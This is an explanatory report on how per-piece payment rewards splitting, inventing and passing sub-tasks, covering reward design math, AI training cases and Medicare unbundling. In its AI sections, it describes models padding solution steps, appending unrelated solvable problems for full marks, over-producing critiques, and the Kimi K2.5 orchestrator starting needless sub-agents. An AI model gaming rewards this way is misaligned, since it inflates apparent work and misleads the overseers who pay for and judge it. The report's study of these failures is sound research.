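# Splitting and inventing sub-tasks when AI agents are paid for each completed piece

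## How payment for each completed piece rewards extra pieces

In piecework, one party pays another for each finished part of a larger job. Economists call the one who sets the job and pays for it the principal, and the one who does the work the agent. The principal can be a person, a firm, or the training process of an AI model. In training, the payment is a reward, which is a number the process uses to adjust the model so that whatever earned the reward becomes more likely next time. No money changes hands, and the model need not want anything, but each extra completed piece still adds to the total reward.

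A sub-solution is a completed piece that the principal accepts and rewards on its own. Many AI systems now divide work among several agents. An orchestrator splits the task into pieces and assigns them to sub-agents, which carry them out. These arrangements share a weakness with ordinary piecework, because the party that decides how many pieces the task has is often the one that collects the fees.

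Principals accept this risk for good reasons. If a model takes a hundred steps and receives a single reward at the end, it is hard to tell during training which steps helped, and rewarding steps along the way gives earlier feedback. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains that rewards for the final result are simple but sparse, while rewards for steps give dense feedback and help with long reasoning but require expensive labels and give a model more ways to earn reward without doing better work. Paying for each piece also compensates partial work. An agent that finishes three quarters of a job and then fails has still produced something, and it may not take the job at all if failure at the last stage means no pay. Where several contributors share a task, paying for each piece also gives each of them credit for their own part.

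### Splitting, manufacturing and passing

An agent that earns a fee for each completed piece can raise the number of paid pieces in three ways. Splitting means cutting work into more pieces than the task needs. A plumber who charges by the visit splits a job by mending one tap on Monday and the other on Tuesday. Manufacturing means creating a problem or a needless sub-task to collect the fee for solving it, as when a mechanic loosens a hose and then bills for tightening it. Passing means handing trivial pieces between agents who share the gain, so that each hand-over earns a fee. Two clerks paid per form could do this by sending one form back and forth for another stamp.

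Splitting increases the number of pieces without changing the real work. Manufacturing adds unnecessary work, and passing may add no work at all. A payment rule that stops one of these may therefore not stop the others.

In a hypothetical example, a report has four genuine pieces: the data, the analysis, the charts and the text. The principal pays $25 for each piece, and each costs the agent $10 to produce. The agent receives $100, spends $40 and keeps $60.

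Now the agent hands in the same report as 20 pieces. The real work still costs $40. Each of the 16 extra pieces adds $2 of overhead for a separate file and a submission form, or $32 in total. The agent spends $72, receives $500 and keeps $428. The principal pays five times as much for the same report, and could inspect all 20 pieces without finding a fault.

In general, let p be the fee per piece and c the overhead of each extra piece, and suppose that the task needs m pieces and that the real work costs K. An agent who submits n pieces makes

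pn − K − c(n − m).

One more piece changes the agent's profit by p − c, where p is the fee per piece and c is the overhead per piece, so splitting is profitable whenever p exceeds c. The cost of the real work does not affect this. The hundredth extra piece adds as much profit as the first, so the agent has reason to keep splitting until the principal refuses pieces that small, overhead rises, or total payment reaches a cap the principal has set.

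Lowering the fee is a poor fix. Suppose the principal notices that reports now arrive in 20 pieces and cuts the fee to $5 per piece, so that a report costs $100 again. Each extra piece still earns the agent $5 and costs it only $2, so splitting remains profitable, while an agent that still submits four honest pieces receives $20 for work that costs $40. A $2 fee would remove the gain from splitting, but the agent would then lose $32 on the report however many pieces it submitted, so nobody would write it.

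### The same moves in model training

Researchers have observed splitting in the training of language models. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on mathematics problems, with rewards from a second model that marked each step of a solution as correct or incorrect. One of their reward formulas put 60% of the weight on whether the whole solution was judged correct and 40% on the share of steps marked correct. Under this formula, the model learned to stretch its solutions by spreading simple additions over several steps. A problem that took 19 steps early in training took 39 later on. This formula gave the lowest accuracy of those the researchers compared.

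Unlike the $25 fee, the reward there depended on the share of steps that were correct, not the number, but padding raises a share too. A solution with three correct steps and one wrong step scores 75%. Splitting each correct step into three raises the score to 90%, even though the error remains.

In the same experiments, models did something close to inventing sub-tasks. When answers didn't have to follow a strict format, models attempted the assigned problem and then added an unrelated one that they could solve. The reward model graded the added problem and gave full marks, while accuracy on test problems fell to near zero.

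Models can pad critiques as well as steps. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model rewarded for writing critiques that matched those of human reviewers. When the reward measured the share of human critiques that the model matched, the model wrote far too many, and its reward rose while its benchmark results got worse. The researchers switched to a measure that also penalizes unmatched critiques. Late in a longer training run, the model began to repeat identical critiques.

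### Paying by size

The obvious repair is to pay for how large a piece is. Let w be the size of a piece and f(w) the payment for it. An agent with work of size a + b can submit it whole for f(a + b), or cut it in two for f(a) + f(b). Splitting never pays, even with no overhead at all, if for all sizes a and b

f(a) + f(b) ≤ f(a + b).

Checking cuts into two is enough, since any finer cut is a series of such cuts. The opposite move is merging, which means submitting two pieces as one because the larger piece pays better. Merging never pays if

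f(a) + f(b) ≥ f(a + b).

A flat fee of $25 per piece rewards splitting, because the same work earns $50 as two pieces and $25 as one. Paying by the square of a piece's size removes the reward for splitting but rewards merging, because two pieces of size 1 earn 2 in total when separate and 4 when merged. Paying by the square root of size rewards splitting but not merging, because the same two pieces earn 2 in total when separate and about 1.41 when merged.

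Merging pieces takes away the reason for paying by the piece, though a principal might not mind it because at first it seems to mean only fewer submissions. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes a training set-up that compared rewards against an average in a way that penalised responses with more steps. The model ended up writing one enormously long step, which left nothing to check step by step. Rahman and colleagues saw the same result when they divided each step's reward by the number of steps, as their model packed entire solutions into a single step.

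Let f(w) be the payment for a piece of size w. If neither splitting a piece nor combining two pieces is to raise the total payment, f must be additive, meaning that f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b). Each of n equal parts then earns one nth of the payment for the whole, so f is proportional to size at every rational size. If payments are never negative, f cannot fall as size grows, because f(a + b) equals f(a) plus an amount that is at least zero. Payments at irrational sizes must therefore lie between those at nearby rational sizes, so f(w) = kw for every size, where k is a constant rate per unit of size.

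In the example, if each genuine piece has size 1 and k is $25, twenty pieces of size 0.2 earn $5 each, or $100 in all, and still cost $72. Profit falls from $60 to $28 because splitting adds $32 of overhead. A mixed rule, which adds a fixed amount F per piece to the size-based payment, avoids rewarding splits only if F does not exceed the overhead of a cut.

Proportional payment is also the best rule when agents share a fixed sum, where a splitter takes money from the other agents and not from the principal. *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards* (Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden, 2019) studies how Bitcoin divides the reward for a new block of transactions among miners, who contribute computing power and can open as many accounts as they like. Only the proportional rule pays out the whole reward, ignores miners' names, and gives them no gain from dividing their computing power among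 accounts or pooling it with others. The proof assumes that miners care only about average earnings. If miners dislike risk and the reward goes to one winner by lottery, no rule that pays anything meets these conditions, but paying each miner a fixed share instead of using a lottery restores the result.

The idea is older than Bitcoin. Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne (2026), in *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents*, trace it to a 1982 paper by O'Neill on dividing a bankrupt estate, where a creditor might split a claim among newcomers, some of them fictitious. Schlegel (2026), in *Bi-Compositional Division Rules*, has since described a continuous range of division rules that runs from those kindest to small claims to those kindest to large ones. Rules on the first side deter merging, rules on the second deter splitting, and only the proportional rule in the middle does both. (Schlegel discloses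 that AI models supplied the ideas for the proofs, with human checking of the results.)

Proportionality is not always possible, though. When a shared server runs the shortest jobs first, the reward is a shorter wait, and a user gains by cutting a long job into short ones. *On Scheduling Fees to Prevent Merging, Splitting, and Transferring of Jobs* proves that, if the server sees the length of a job but not its owner, no system of cash transfers prevents both splitting and merging. No such system can prevent all transfers of work among three or more users either. Moulin (2008), in *Proportional scheduling, split-proofness, and merge-proofness*, prevents both splitting and merging with a lottery that draws the job that goes last with probability proportional to size, then repeats the draw with the remaining jobs. This works if users care only about their average wait.

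### Where proportional payment falls short

A proportional rule still pays for invented work. If the agent invents two more pieces of size 1 at a cost of $10 each, and the principal accepts them, the agent makes a profit of $15 on each. Lowering the rate does not solve this, because any rate that makes real work worth doing also makes invented work worth doing, provided the invented work costs no more. The rule also still pays for passing work on, wherever a hand-over counts as work of some size.

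The rule also needs a measure of size that the agent cannot inflate, and such measures are hard to find. Companies that sell access to language models charge by the token, a fragment of text such as a word or part of one. In *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) point out that the same text can be split into tokens in several ways. A provider whose model wrote "Damascus" as two tokens could report four and charge double. They prove that, among prices that add up token by token, only a price based on characters removes this incentive. In their simulations with one small model, a provider who reported only plausible tokens could still overcharge by up to 11.2% under the loosest setting and 0.28% under the strictest. They did not find a real provider overcharging this way. They concede that charging by the character still rewards a provider for making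 its model wordier.

A principal can demand proof of size, but honest agents also bear the cost of proving it. Zumer and colleagues model creditors who bear one cost for each true dollar they claim and an equal or higher cost for each false one. When a fixed estate is divided in proportion to claims, creditors report truthfully in every case only if proving a true dollar is free and claiming a false one costs at least a dollar, because the gain from claiming one more dollar ranges from almost nothing to almost a dollar, depending on what the others claim. Proportional division, the rule that best withstands splitting, is therefore bad at eliciting honest reports of size when proof is costly. An open-ended rate is easier to protect because every extra unit earns the same amount, k. Proof has to cost less than k per true unit and more than k per false one.

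### When an extra piece is real

An extra piece is justified if it improves the finished task, speeds it up or makes it easier to check, so a large number of pieces is not suspicious in itself. Twenty sub-agents working at once might finish a report in a day when one agent would need a week. A separate file with the calculation behind a chart can help a reader catch an error. But the split is artificial if one agent writes the same 20 pieces in sequence and then joins them together.

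The principal wants an extra piece when its value to the principal, v, exceeds the overhead c, but the agent supplies it whenever the fee p exceeds c. At a fee of $25 and an overhead of $2, the agent will supply pieces that are worth nothing. The principal often cannot see v, because the agent knows the task better. Ease of checking is probably the easiest of the three benefits to fake, since small pieces look easy to inspect. In one set-up that Rahman and colleagues tried, solutions kept getting longer, and the reward model had trouble judging them and marked few steps as wrong.

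Even a useful piece of work doesn't need its own fee. Bohren and Kravitz (2013), in *Incentives for Spot Market Labor When Output is Unverifiable*, give the example of a website that hires strangers to screen images, 5% of which are obscene. Looking at an image costs a worker $0.02 of effort. The site can check a worker only by giving the same image to a second one, and its harshest penalty is withholding pay. A worker who approves everything unseen is right 95% of the time, so the wage has to reach $0.40 to make looking worthwhile, and two workers per image cost $0.80. If the site hands out images in batches of ten, duplicates only some of them and pays nothing unless every checked answer agrees, the cost falls to just under $0.10 an image. Their model deals with workers who shirk rather than workers who split tasks, but it treats how finely to divide a task and what to pay for as separate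 decisions, whereas piecework combines them.

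## Kimi K2.5: an orchestrator rewarded for starting and finishing sub-agents

In early 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI described a padding problem in Kimi K2.5, a model it was training to delegate work. The model can act as an orchestrator for up to 100 sub-agents. The technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026), by the company's Kimi Team, describes the training method, Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning (PARL). For part of the training, PARL rewards the orchestrator for starting sub-agents and for getting their sub-tasks finished, as well as for the final answer.

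### Only the orchestrator learns

Each training attempt begins with a task, such as collecting facts from many websites. At every stage, the orchestrator either uses a tool itself or creates several sub-agents and gives each an assignment. The sub-agents work at the same time and send back their results. The orchestrator reads these and decides what to do next, until it submits an answer. The training process then scores the attempt and adjusts the orchestrator.

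The sub-agents run on frozen copies of the model, saved partway through earlier training, so they never change in response to the score. *Kimi K2.5* gives two reasons for this. First, a single final score is a poor guide to which sub-agents helped, just as it is to which steps helped, because the answer can be right despite a sub-agent's mistakes or wrong despite its good work. Second, training the orchestrator and sub-agents together is unstable, since each would have to adapt to others that keep changing. With frozen sub-agents, the orchestrator can treat their answers like the results of a web search. To save computing power, the team started with small models as sub-agents and moved to larger ones later.

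Freezing the sub-agents also limits gaming, though the team doesn't give this as a reason. A frozen sub-agent can't learn to pad its work or collude with the orchestrator. But the orchestrator still chooses the assignments, and it can learn which kinds its sub-agents nearly always finish.

### What each part of the reward pays for

The reward for one attempt is

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf.

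The last term, r_perf, scores the quality of the final solution. The term r_parallel, which the team calls an "instantiation reward", rewards the creation of sub-agents. The finish rate, r_finish, rewards sub-tasks that the sub-agents complete successfully. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much these two bonuses count.

Each bonus is meant to prevent a particular failure. Without r_parallel, the orchestrator may do everything itself and never delegate, which the team calls serial collapse. An orchestrator that has not yet learned to divide work will probably divide it badly, so its early attempts at delegation score worse than working alone, and training steers it away from delegating before it can improve. Rewarding it for starting sub-agents keeps it experimenting with delegation.

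That bonus creates the opposite failure, which the team calls spurious parallelism. The orchestrator starts many sub-agents without dividing the task in any meaningful way, because each new one raises the bonus. The team classes this as reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing what the designers wanted. In this report's terms, it is splitting, and it can become manufacturing when the assignments have nothing to do with the task. The finish rate is meant to discourage it.

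Rewarding the finish rate discourages the orchestrator from creating impossible sub-tasks but does little to discourage trivial ones. *Kimi K2.5* gives neither a formula for r_parallel nor values for the weights, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose that each sub-agent adds 0.01 to the orchestrator's reward and that the finish rate has a weight of 0.2. The orchestrator starts four sub-agents on genuine sub-tasks, and three of them finish. The table compares this with the results of adding more sub-agents.

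| Sub-agents started | Finish rate | Paid for starting | Paid for finishing | Total bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 genuine | 3/4 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 4 genuine, 4 impossible | 3/8 | 0.08 | 0.075 | 0.155 |
| 4 genuine, 4 trivial | 7/8 | 0.08 | 0.175 | 0.255 |
| 4 genuine, 16 impossible | 3/20 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| 4 genuine, 16 trivial | 19/20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.39 |

Adding four impossible sub-tasks lowers the bonus, while adding four trivial ones raises it. More generally, if F of n sub-agents finish, then one more sub-agent with a probability q of finishing changes the expected finish rate by

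(q − F/n) / (n + 1).

This is positive whenever q is higher than the current finish rate. The orchestrator therefore gains from any sub-task that is easier than average, whether or not the task needs it. It can also gain by leaving out a hard sub-task that the task needs, at least until r_perf falls.

The row with 16 impossible sub-tasks shows another weakness. Failures can reduce the orchestrator's reward by at most the 0.15 it was earning for finished work, but the reward for starting sub-agents keeps growing. With these numbers, the orchestrator gets a higher reward for creating more than 11 impossible sub-tasks than for creating none. Rewarding the finish rate reliably prevents impossible sub-tasks only if r_parallel levels off or has a small enough weight. Moonshot's version may well meet one of these conditions, but the published formula isn't enough to tell.

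Sources disagree about what the two bonuses measure. Zhang's May 2026 survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, describes r_parallel as a reward for speed-up over a serial baseline. That would be a much safer reward, because sixteen trivial sub-agents don't make a job any faster and so would earn nothing. But the technical report and the launch post on Kimi's website both call it an instantiation reward. This description is the better guide, because it comes from the company itself and because spurious parallelism is much easier to explain if the orchestrator earns something just for starting sub-agents. Zhang also describes r_finish as a reward for sub-agents reaching termination, where the company refers to successful completion. If stopping were enough, a sub-agent that gave up or returned a wrong answer would count as finished, and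 the orchestrator would be rewarded even for impossible sub-tasks.

### Reducing the bonuses to zero

The team's next defence is to anneal both weights, lowering them gradually to zero. The launch post on Kimi's website describes this as encouraging parallelism early in training and then shifting the focus to task success. Once both weights are zero, every total in the table above is also zero, and only the final answer is rewarded. If delegation improves answers, the orchestrator should have learned to delegate by then, and r_perf alone still reinforces it.

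If the weights fall too early, the orchestrator may go back to working alone, but if they fall too late, it will have spent much of its training practising the hack. Zhang found no principled way to set such a schedule in any of the work surveyed, and suggests basing it on a measurable sign that training has settled rather than on the number of training steps.

Annealing also removes the reward for needless sub-agents without penalizing them. The team's training algorithm compares the score of each attempt with the average score of several attempts at the same problem. If the score depends only on the answer, an attempt padded with needless sub-agents scores the same as a lean one that reaches an equally good answer, so training doesn't favor the lean one. A habit of padding learned in the early phase could therefore persist after the bonus is gone. This is an inference from the formula,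 and Moonshot has published no measurement that would confirm or refute it.

### Counting critical steps

The remaining defence is a limit on time. Moonshot doesn't count all the steps that the agents take. It counts critical steps, which approximate how long someone would have to wait for the answer. For an attempt with T stages, *Kimi K2.5* defines

CriticalSteps = Σₜ ( S_main(t) + maxᵢ S_sub,i(t) ), for t = 1 to T.

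Here S_main(t) is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage t, usually one, and S_sub,i(t) is the number taken by sub-agent i in that stage. Only the slowest sub-agent in each group counts, because the others finish while it is still working.

As another example with invented numbers, a task might need four independent searches of 30 steps each, then 5 steps to write up the results.

| Arrangement | Critical steps | All steps |
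|---|---|---|
| One agent does everything | 125 | 125 |
| Useful split: four sub-agents search, the orchestrator writes up | (1 + 30) + 5 = 36 | 126 |
| Useless split: one sub-agent does the whole task beside 19 trivial ones of 2 steps each, and the orchestrator hands in the result | (1 + 125) + 1 = 127 | 165 |
| Useful split plus 16 trivial sub-agents of 2 steps each | (1 + 30) + 5 = 36 | 158 |

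Under a limit of 50 critical steps, the useful split finishes in time, while the useless split and the agent working alone both run out of steps. Starting 20 sub-agents does not help if one of them still has to do all the work. Because of the limit, r_perf rewards a useful split without any bonus for the number of pieces.

In the last row, 16 trivial sub-agents add 32 steps of computation but no critical steps, because they finish long before the searches do. Padding adds critical steps only when it lengthens the slowest branch or needs extra stages. If the orchestrator started the same 16 sub-agents one after another, each would add 3 critical steps and the total would rise to 84. So as long as λ₁ is above zero, trivial sub-agents that run alongside real ones earn a bonus without using up any of the limit. The team notes that excessive sub-tasks bring little benefit under this measure unless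 they shorten the slowest branch. Its reinforcement learning also includes a reward for economical use of tokens, but the team doesn't mention sub-agents when describing that reward.

Penalising the total amount of work would close this gap. *E³-Orch* (2026) describes another orchestrator that learns while its sub-agents stay frozen. Its training objective favours good task performance, low execution cost and "completeness", meaning that plans are well formed and executable. Like Moonshot's finish rate, the completeness reward doesn't rule out trivial sub-tasks, since they are executable too. But if execution cost covers every sub-agent, the padded split in the last row scores worse than the useful one.

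Moonshot also chose training tasks that suit delegation, such as broad searches across many sources, analysis of long documents and large batches of downloads. A single agent would struggle to complete these within the limits on steps and tool calls, so the orchestrator has reason to delegate even though its instructions never tell it to. However, an orchestrator trained mostly on such tasks gets little practice in recognising when to do the work itself.

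### What Moonshot has and has not published

According to *Kimi K2.5*, the swarm of agents beats the same model working alone on all three benchmarks the team tried. On BrowseComp, which tests hard web research, the score rises from 60.6% to 78.4%. On WideSearch, which tests collecting many facts, it rises from 72.7% to 79.0%, and the swarm reaches a given level of quality 3 to 4.5 times faster. On an in-house benchmark, it rises from 41.6% to 58.3%.

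These gains are probably real but smaller than they look. The in-house tasks were built to reward parallel work. On BrowseComp, the lone agent reaches 74.9% if it discards old material when its working memory fills up, which cuts the swarm's lead from 17.8 points to 3.5. We also can't tell from a better score how many of the swarm's sub-agents were necessary. The team reports that accuracy and parallelism both rose during training, but that could happen whether the orchestrator was only learning to divide tasks well or was also adding some unnecessary sub-agents.

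Zhang points out that the exact annealing schedules are not public, and that Moonshot has released too little about its data, optimizer and ablations (experiments that remove one component to see its effect) for anyone else to reproduce PARL. Without ablation results, readers can't tell how much the finish rate, the annealing and the critical-steps limit each contributed. The team says spurious parallelism dramatically raises measures of parallelism, but gives no figure for how often it occurred or how much of it remained at the end.

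The reward explained above is for K2.5. Moonshot has since released newer models, which may use a different one. Zhang reports that K2.6 can run up to 300 sub-agents over 4,000 coordinated steps, but treats this as information about deployment rather than training. Kimi (2026) announced the next model, K3, and promised more details on its training. A 47-page technical report followed, which codepointer describes in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*.

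### How much delegation is worth

A bonus for starting sub-agents makes sense if more delegation generally makes work better or faster. Several studies from 2026 suggest that whether it does depends heavily on the task.

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as orchestrators on 400 tasks of eight kinds, including batch downloads, long reports and the diagnosis of software failures. All ten drew their sub-agents from the same pool of six models, which included one of the ten, Claude Haiku 4.5. The study measured each orchestrator's parallelism rate (the average number of sub-agents running at once while any are running) and parallelism gain (the combined duration of all model and tool calls divided by the time the job took).

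Kimi K2.5 had the highest parallelism rate of the ten, but its parallelism gain was no higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6's, which ran slightly fewer sub-agents at once. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest gain with only a moderate rate. Kimi K2.5 ranked ninth in average accuracy with 32.8, compared with 50.5 for GPT-5.4, the best orchestrator.

One would expect this from a model that had learned to start more sub-agents than it could use, but the evidence is weak. The benchmark barred orchestrators from using tools or answering on their own, so they had to delegate even when it was pointless. Kimi K2.5 was also working with unfamiliar sub-agents. In addition, trivial sub-agents can inflate parallelism gain. In the earlier example, if every step takes equally long, the useful split has a gain of 126/36, or 3.5. Adding 16 trivial sub-agents raises this to 158/36, or about 4.4, although the job finishes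 no sooner.

Gao and colleagues also checked whether swarms do better only because they spend more. They let a single Claude Haiku 4.5 agent keep revising its work until it had spent as much as a swarm led by the same model. On long-text generation, the extra spending raised the single agent's score from 26.2 to 31.3, but the swarm scored 40.5. The swarm also stayed ahead on two of the other three tasks. Some of that lead may come from the swarm's access to other models.

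Delegation looks less valuable in programming. Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, asked agents to build whole programs and scored them on hidden tests. They drew 30 tasks at random from each of two benchmarks. In NL2Repo, the agent works from a written specification, and in ProgramBench it can also run a finished copy of the program it has to rebuild. They compared a single agent working alone in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, with a main agent that was allowed to delegate "when useful". The main agent delegated in every run.

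| Benchmark and model | Alone: tests passed | With sub-agents: tests passed | Alone: mean cost | With sub-agents: mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7% | 70.6% | $3.02 | $11.56 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% | 77.4% | $5.69 | $18.32 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% | 84.2% | $5.50 | $14.30 |

At equal cost, the single agent did as well or better. The score differences are also small compared with chance variation, since two runs of the same set-up on one ProgramBench task differed by about 7 points on average. More than half of the gain with GPT-6.1 Sol came from a single task. Nobody rewarded these agents for each sub-agent, so the study doesn't test padding, but it shows that an agent free to delegate may do so every time, even when the benefit is slight.

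Sub-agents helped more on hard tasks. On sixteen hard ProgramBench tasks, they raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by an average of 8.8 points, at nearly four times the cost. Lyu and colleagues got 6.7 of those points from a single agent by instructing it to try out the finished program thoroughly before writing any code, which raised its cost by only half. The median gains were smaller, at 4.9 points for sub-agents and 1.3 for the instruction. With GPT-6.1 Sol, which checks its own work for longer, sub-agents added just 2.8 points and the instruction did not help. Much of the gain from delegation came from extra checking, which a single agent can also do.

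In one case from the same study, the sub-agents did their parts, but the combined program was worse than one written by a single agent. The task was to build an interpreter for the programming language Lua. The main agent wrote the core and gave each of nine standard libraries to a sub-agent. The single agent's version passed 76 tests that this one failed, and 69 of those tests depended on a connection between the core and the libraries that no agent had built. Each set-up was run only once. A reward for finished sub-tasks would probably have given full credit for all nine libraries.

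Some models delegate more selectively. In a smaller trial with one run per set-up, Lyu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same permission on ten ProgramBench tasks. On six tasks, it started at most two sub-agents and scored within 2 points of a single agent. It started between 4 and 13 sub-agents on the other four, and its score rose by 12.6 to 18.6 points on three of those.

*When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for such differences. It treats a task as a network of interdependent steps and looks for places where cutting a single connection would leave two independent parts. Tasks with such places are good candidates for sub-agents, and other tasks are better left to one agent. In the paper's experiments with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a single agent solved 76.7% of a set of command-line tasks, while three general-purpose multi-agent methods solved between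 67.5% and 71.5%. On a set of everyday assistant tasks, the single agent scored 53.6 and the multi-agent methods scored 52.7, 59.9 and 65.9. A fixed bonus for every sub-agent would encourage delegation equally on both sets of tasks.

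## Medical billing: separate charges for one procedure and single payments for a whole episode

Medicine is the best-measured human case of payment by the piece. Medicare, the public insurance program that covers mostly older Americans, has traditionally paid doctors and hospitals a fee for each service. The program is the principal, and the doctors and hospitals are its agents. Medicare keeps a record of every claim, and in 2016 it began a randomized test of single payments for a whole episode of care.

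Some of this applies to software agents. A doctor gains by adding a service whenever the fee exceeds the cost of providing it, and an agent paid per sub-task gains from adding sub-tasks in the same way. Medicare also sees a list of codes submitted by whoever collects the fees, rather than the work itself.

Other parts of the comparison don't apply to AI agents. Professional ethics keep many doctors from cheating even when it would be profitable, and a doctor who gets caught can lose the license to practice. Hospitals also adapt slowly, because a new way of discharging patients requires new staff, contracts and habits. A training process can try thousands of variations and reinforce whichever ones are rewarded, so software agents would probably exploit a loose payment rule faster and more fully than doctors do. But a principal can log every step a software agent takes, while Medicare can't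 watch every operation.

### How one operation becomes two charges

Under fee-for-service payment, a doctor bills for work using standard five-character codes, each with its own fee. Some codes cover a single step, and others cover a whole procedure, including its steps. Unbundling means billing one procedure as several by listing the steps under their own codes instead of using the code that covers them all. The surgeon operates exactly as before, so splitting the procedure adds little overhead beyond extra lines on the claim.

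In a fusion of the lower spine, for example, the surgeon joins two neighboring vertebrae so that they grow into one bone. Code 22612 covers placing bone graft along the back and sides of the vertebrae, and code 22630 covers placing it in the disc space between them. When a patient needs both techniques at the same level of the spine, the correct code is 22633. A surgeon who bills 22612 and 22630 instead has unbundled the operation.

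Suppose Medicare pays $1,500 for each technique alone and $1,900 for the combination (these prices are invented). The correct claim would bring $1,900. An unbundled claim, which bills the techniques separately, would bring $3,000, or $2,250 if Medicare halves the fee for the second operation, as it usually does when both are done in the same session.

A combined operation needs only one anesthetic, one opening and one closing, so it costs less than two separate operations and should have a lower price. That lower price creates the temptation to bill the two parts separately, because they earn more that way. Any price list that passes on the savings from doing two things together creates the same temptation, so the payer needs some other way to stop agents from billing the parts separately.

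### Automatic checks on the codes

MedPAC (2026), the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, notes that contractors processed over 1.1 billion fee-for-service claims in fiscal year 2023, worth $431.5 billion. The average claim was therefore about $390, which is too little to justify having someone read the medical record each time. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, relies heavily on automatic checks, which it calls edits. Its National Correct Coding Initiative (NCCI) uses three kinds. CMS gave these estimates of their savings in its report to Congress for fiscal year 2024:

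| Edit | What it stops | Estimated savings |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure-to-procedure | Pairs of codes that one provider should not generally bill for the same patient on the same day | $151.1 million |
| Medically unlikely | More units of a service than nearly all correct claims contain for one patient, provider and day | $489.9 million |
| Add-on code | A supplementary service billed without the main procedure it belongs to | $15.5 million |

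The procedure-to-procedure edits deal most directly with unbundling. Noridian's *National Correct Coding Initiative (NCCI)*, a guide from a Medicare claims contractor, explains that column one of the table lists the comprehensive code and column two lists the component code. If a claim contains both, Medicare pays for the comprehensive code and rejects the component code.

A surgeon who uses one fusion technique at one level of the spine and the other technique at a different level can correctly bill 22612 and 22630 together. For many pairs of codes, CMS therefore lets the provider add a two-character modifier to indicate that the services were distinct, which allows the second payment. This exception depends on a statement by the person who gains from it, and the automatic check doesn't include the medical record, which is the only way to confirm the statement.

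Caps on units need no such judgment. A patient has only one appendix, so a cap of one appendix removal never denies an honest surgeon payment. When patients need different amounts of a service, the cap has to be high enough for those who need the most, and a provider can bill up to it for everyone else. A daily cap also doesn't stop providers from spreading work over several days, as the plumber could by mending one tap on Monday and the other on Tuesday.

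Add-on edits make payment for one piece of work depend on another. Code 22634, for example, covers an additional level of the spine in a combined fusion, so Medicare should pay for it only alongside a main procedure such as 22633.

Together, the three kinds of edit saved about $656 million, or roughly 15 cents for every $100 of claims if the total for 2024 was close to that for 2023. This is a poor measure of how common unbundling is, because some rejected claims were surely honest mistakes and the figure leaves out any unbundling that got past the edits. It also leaves out claims that providers never sent because they expected a rejection. CMS acknowledges this deterrent effect but can't easily measure it.

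CMS also estimates that 7.66% of fee-for-service payments in 2024 were improper. That rate covers every kind of error, including underpayments and missing paperwork, so it does not measure fraud or unbundling alone.

CMS's *Medicare NCCI FAQ Library* explains that these edits check for correct coding, not medical necessity, and ignore diagnosis codes. A surgeon who performs a needless fusion and bills it correctly as 22633 gets paid, so the edits deter splitting but not manufacturing unnecessary procedures.

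CMS mostly deals with suppliers it suspects of billing for things patients didn't need or never received by removing them. It estimates that all its Medicare integrity work saved $26.3 billion in fiscal year 2024, including $9.3 billion from action against suppliers with suspicious bills for urinary catheters. Nearly all of that $9.3 billion is what CMS expected to save by revoking those suppliers' right to bill, so it depends on a guess about what they would have billed otherwise. The $9.3 billion is still 14 times the savings from the coding edits. Revocation works only if the supplier can't easily return under another name, which is partly why CMS screens new applicants, with fingerprint checks for the riskiest types.

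### One price for a whole episode

Medicare can pay one price for a whole episode of care, such as a knee replacement and the recovery that follows, instead of policing separate charges. *The Effects of a Nationwide Medicare Bundled Payment Reform Program*, a summary by the randomized-trial research center J-PAL, places this bundled payment between two extremes. Fee-for-service can encourage too much care, while capitation, a fixed sum per patient regardless of how much care they receive, can encourage too little.

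The Comprehensive Care for Joint Replacement (CJR) model, which began in April 2016, applied episode-based payment to hip and knee replacements. An episode started with the hospital stay and ended 90 days after discharge. It included nearly all the patient's care in that time, from the surgeon's services to weeks in a nursing facility.

Under CJR, providers still billed Medicare for each service instead of receiving one payment for the whole episode. At the end of each year, CMS compared a hospital's average spending per episode with a target price. A hospital below the target received the difference as a bonus, up to a limit, if its quality score was high enough. From the second year on, a hospital above the target had to pay back some of the difference. In Becker's Hospital Review's *10 years after CMS’ first mandatory bundled payment model*, the health policy researcher Karen Joynt Maddox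 objects that such schemes "aren't really bundled payment programs" and would be better called target price programs.

The target still changes what an extra service is worth to a hospital. Suppose the target is $25,000, a hospital's episodes cost Medicare $24,000 on average, and the bonus is capped at 5% of the target, or $1,250. The hospital earns a bonus of $1,000 per episode. If it adds a needless $500 visit to each episode, it collects the $500 fee but loses $500 of its bonus, so it is worse off by whatever the visit cost to provide. If another clinic bills for the visit, the hospital loses $500 and gains nothing. The hospital therefore has a reason to look for needless services by other providers, and it is much better placed than Medicare to find them.

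This works only within the limits on gains and losses. If gains are limited to 5% of the target, a hospital whose episodes cost $23,000 is $2,000 under the target but receives only $1,250, so adding a $500 visit doesn't change its bonus. In CJR's first year, which had this limit and no penalties, a hospital far above the target also lost nothing by adding a visit. CMS planned to raise both limits to 20% of the target by the fifth year.

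### What the lottery showed

CMS chose the hospitals by drawing metropolitan areas at random, which is rare for a government payment reform. Of the 196 eligible areas, it drew 75 for CJR and kept the other 121 as a comparison group. Areas with higher past spending were more likely to be selected, with chances ranging from 30% in the lowest-spending quarter to 45% in the highest, so researchers have to compare areas within the same spending group.

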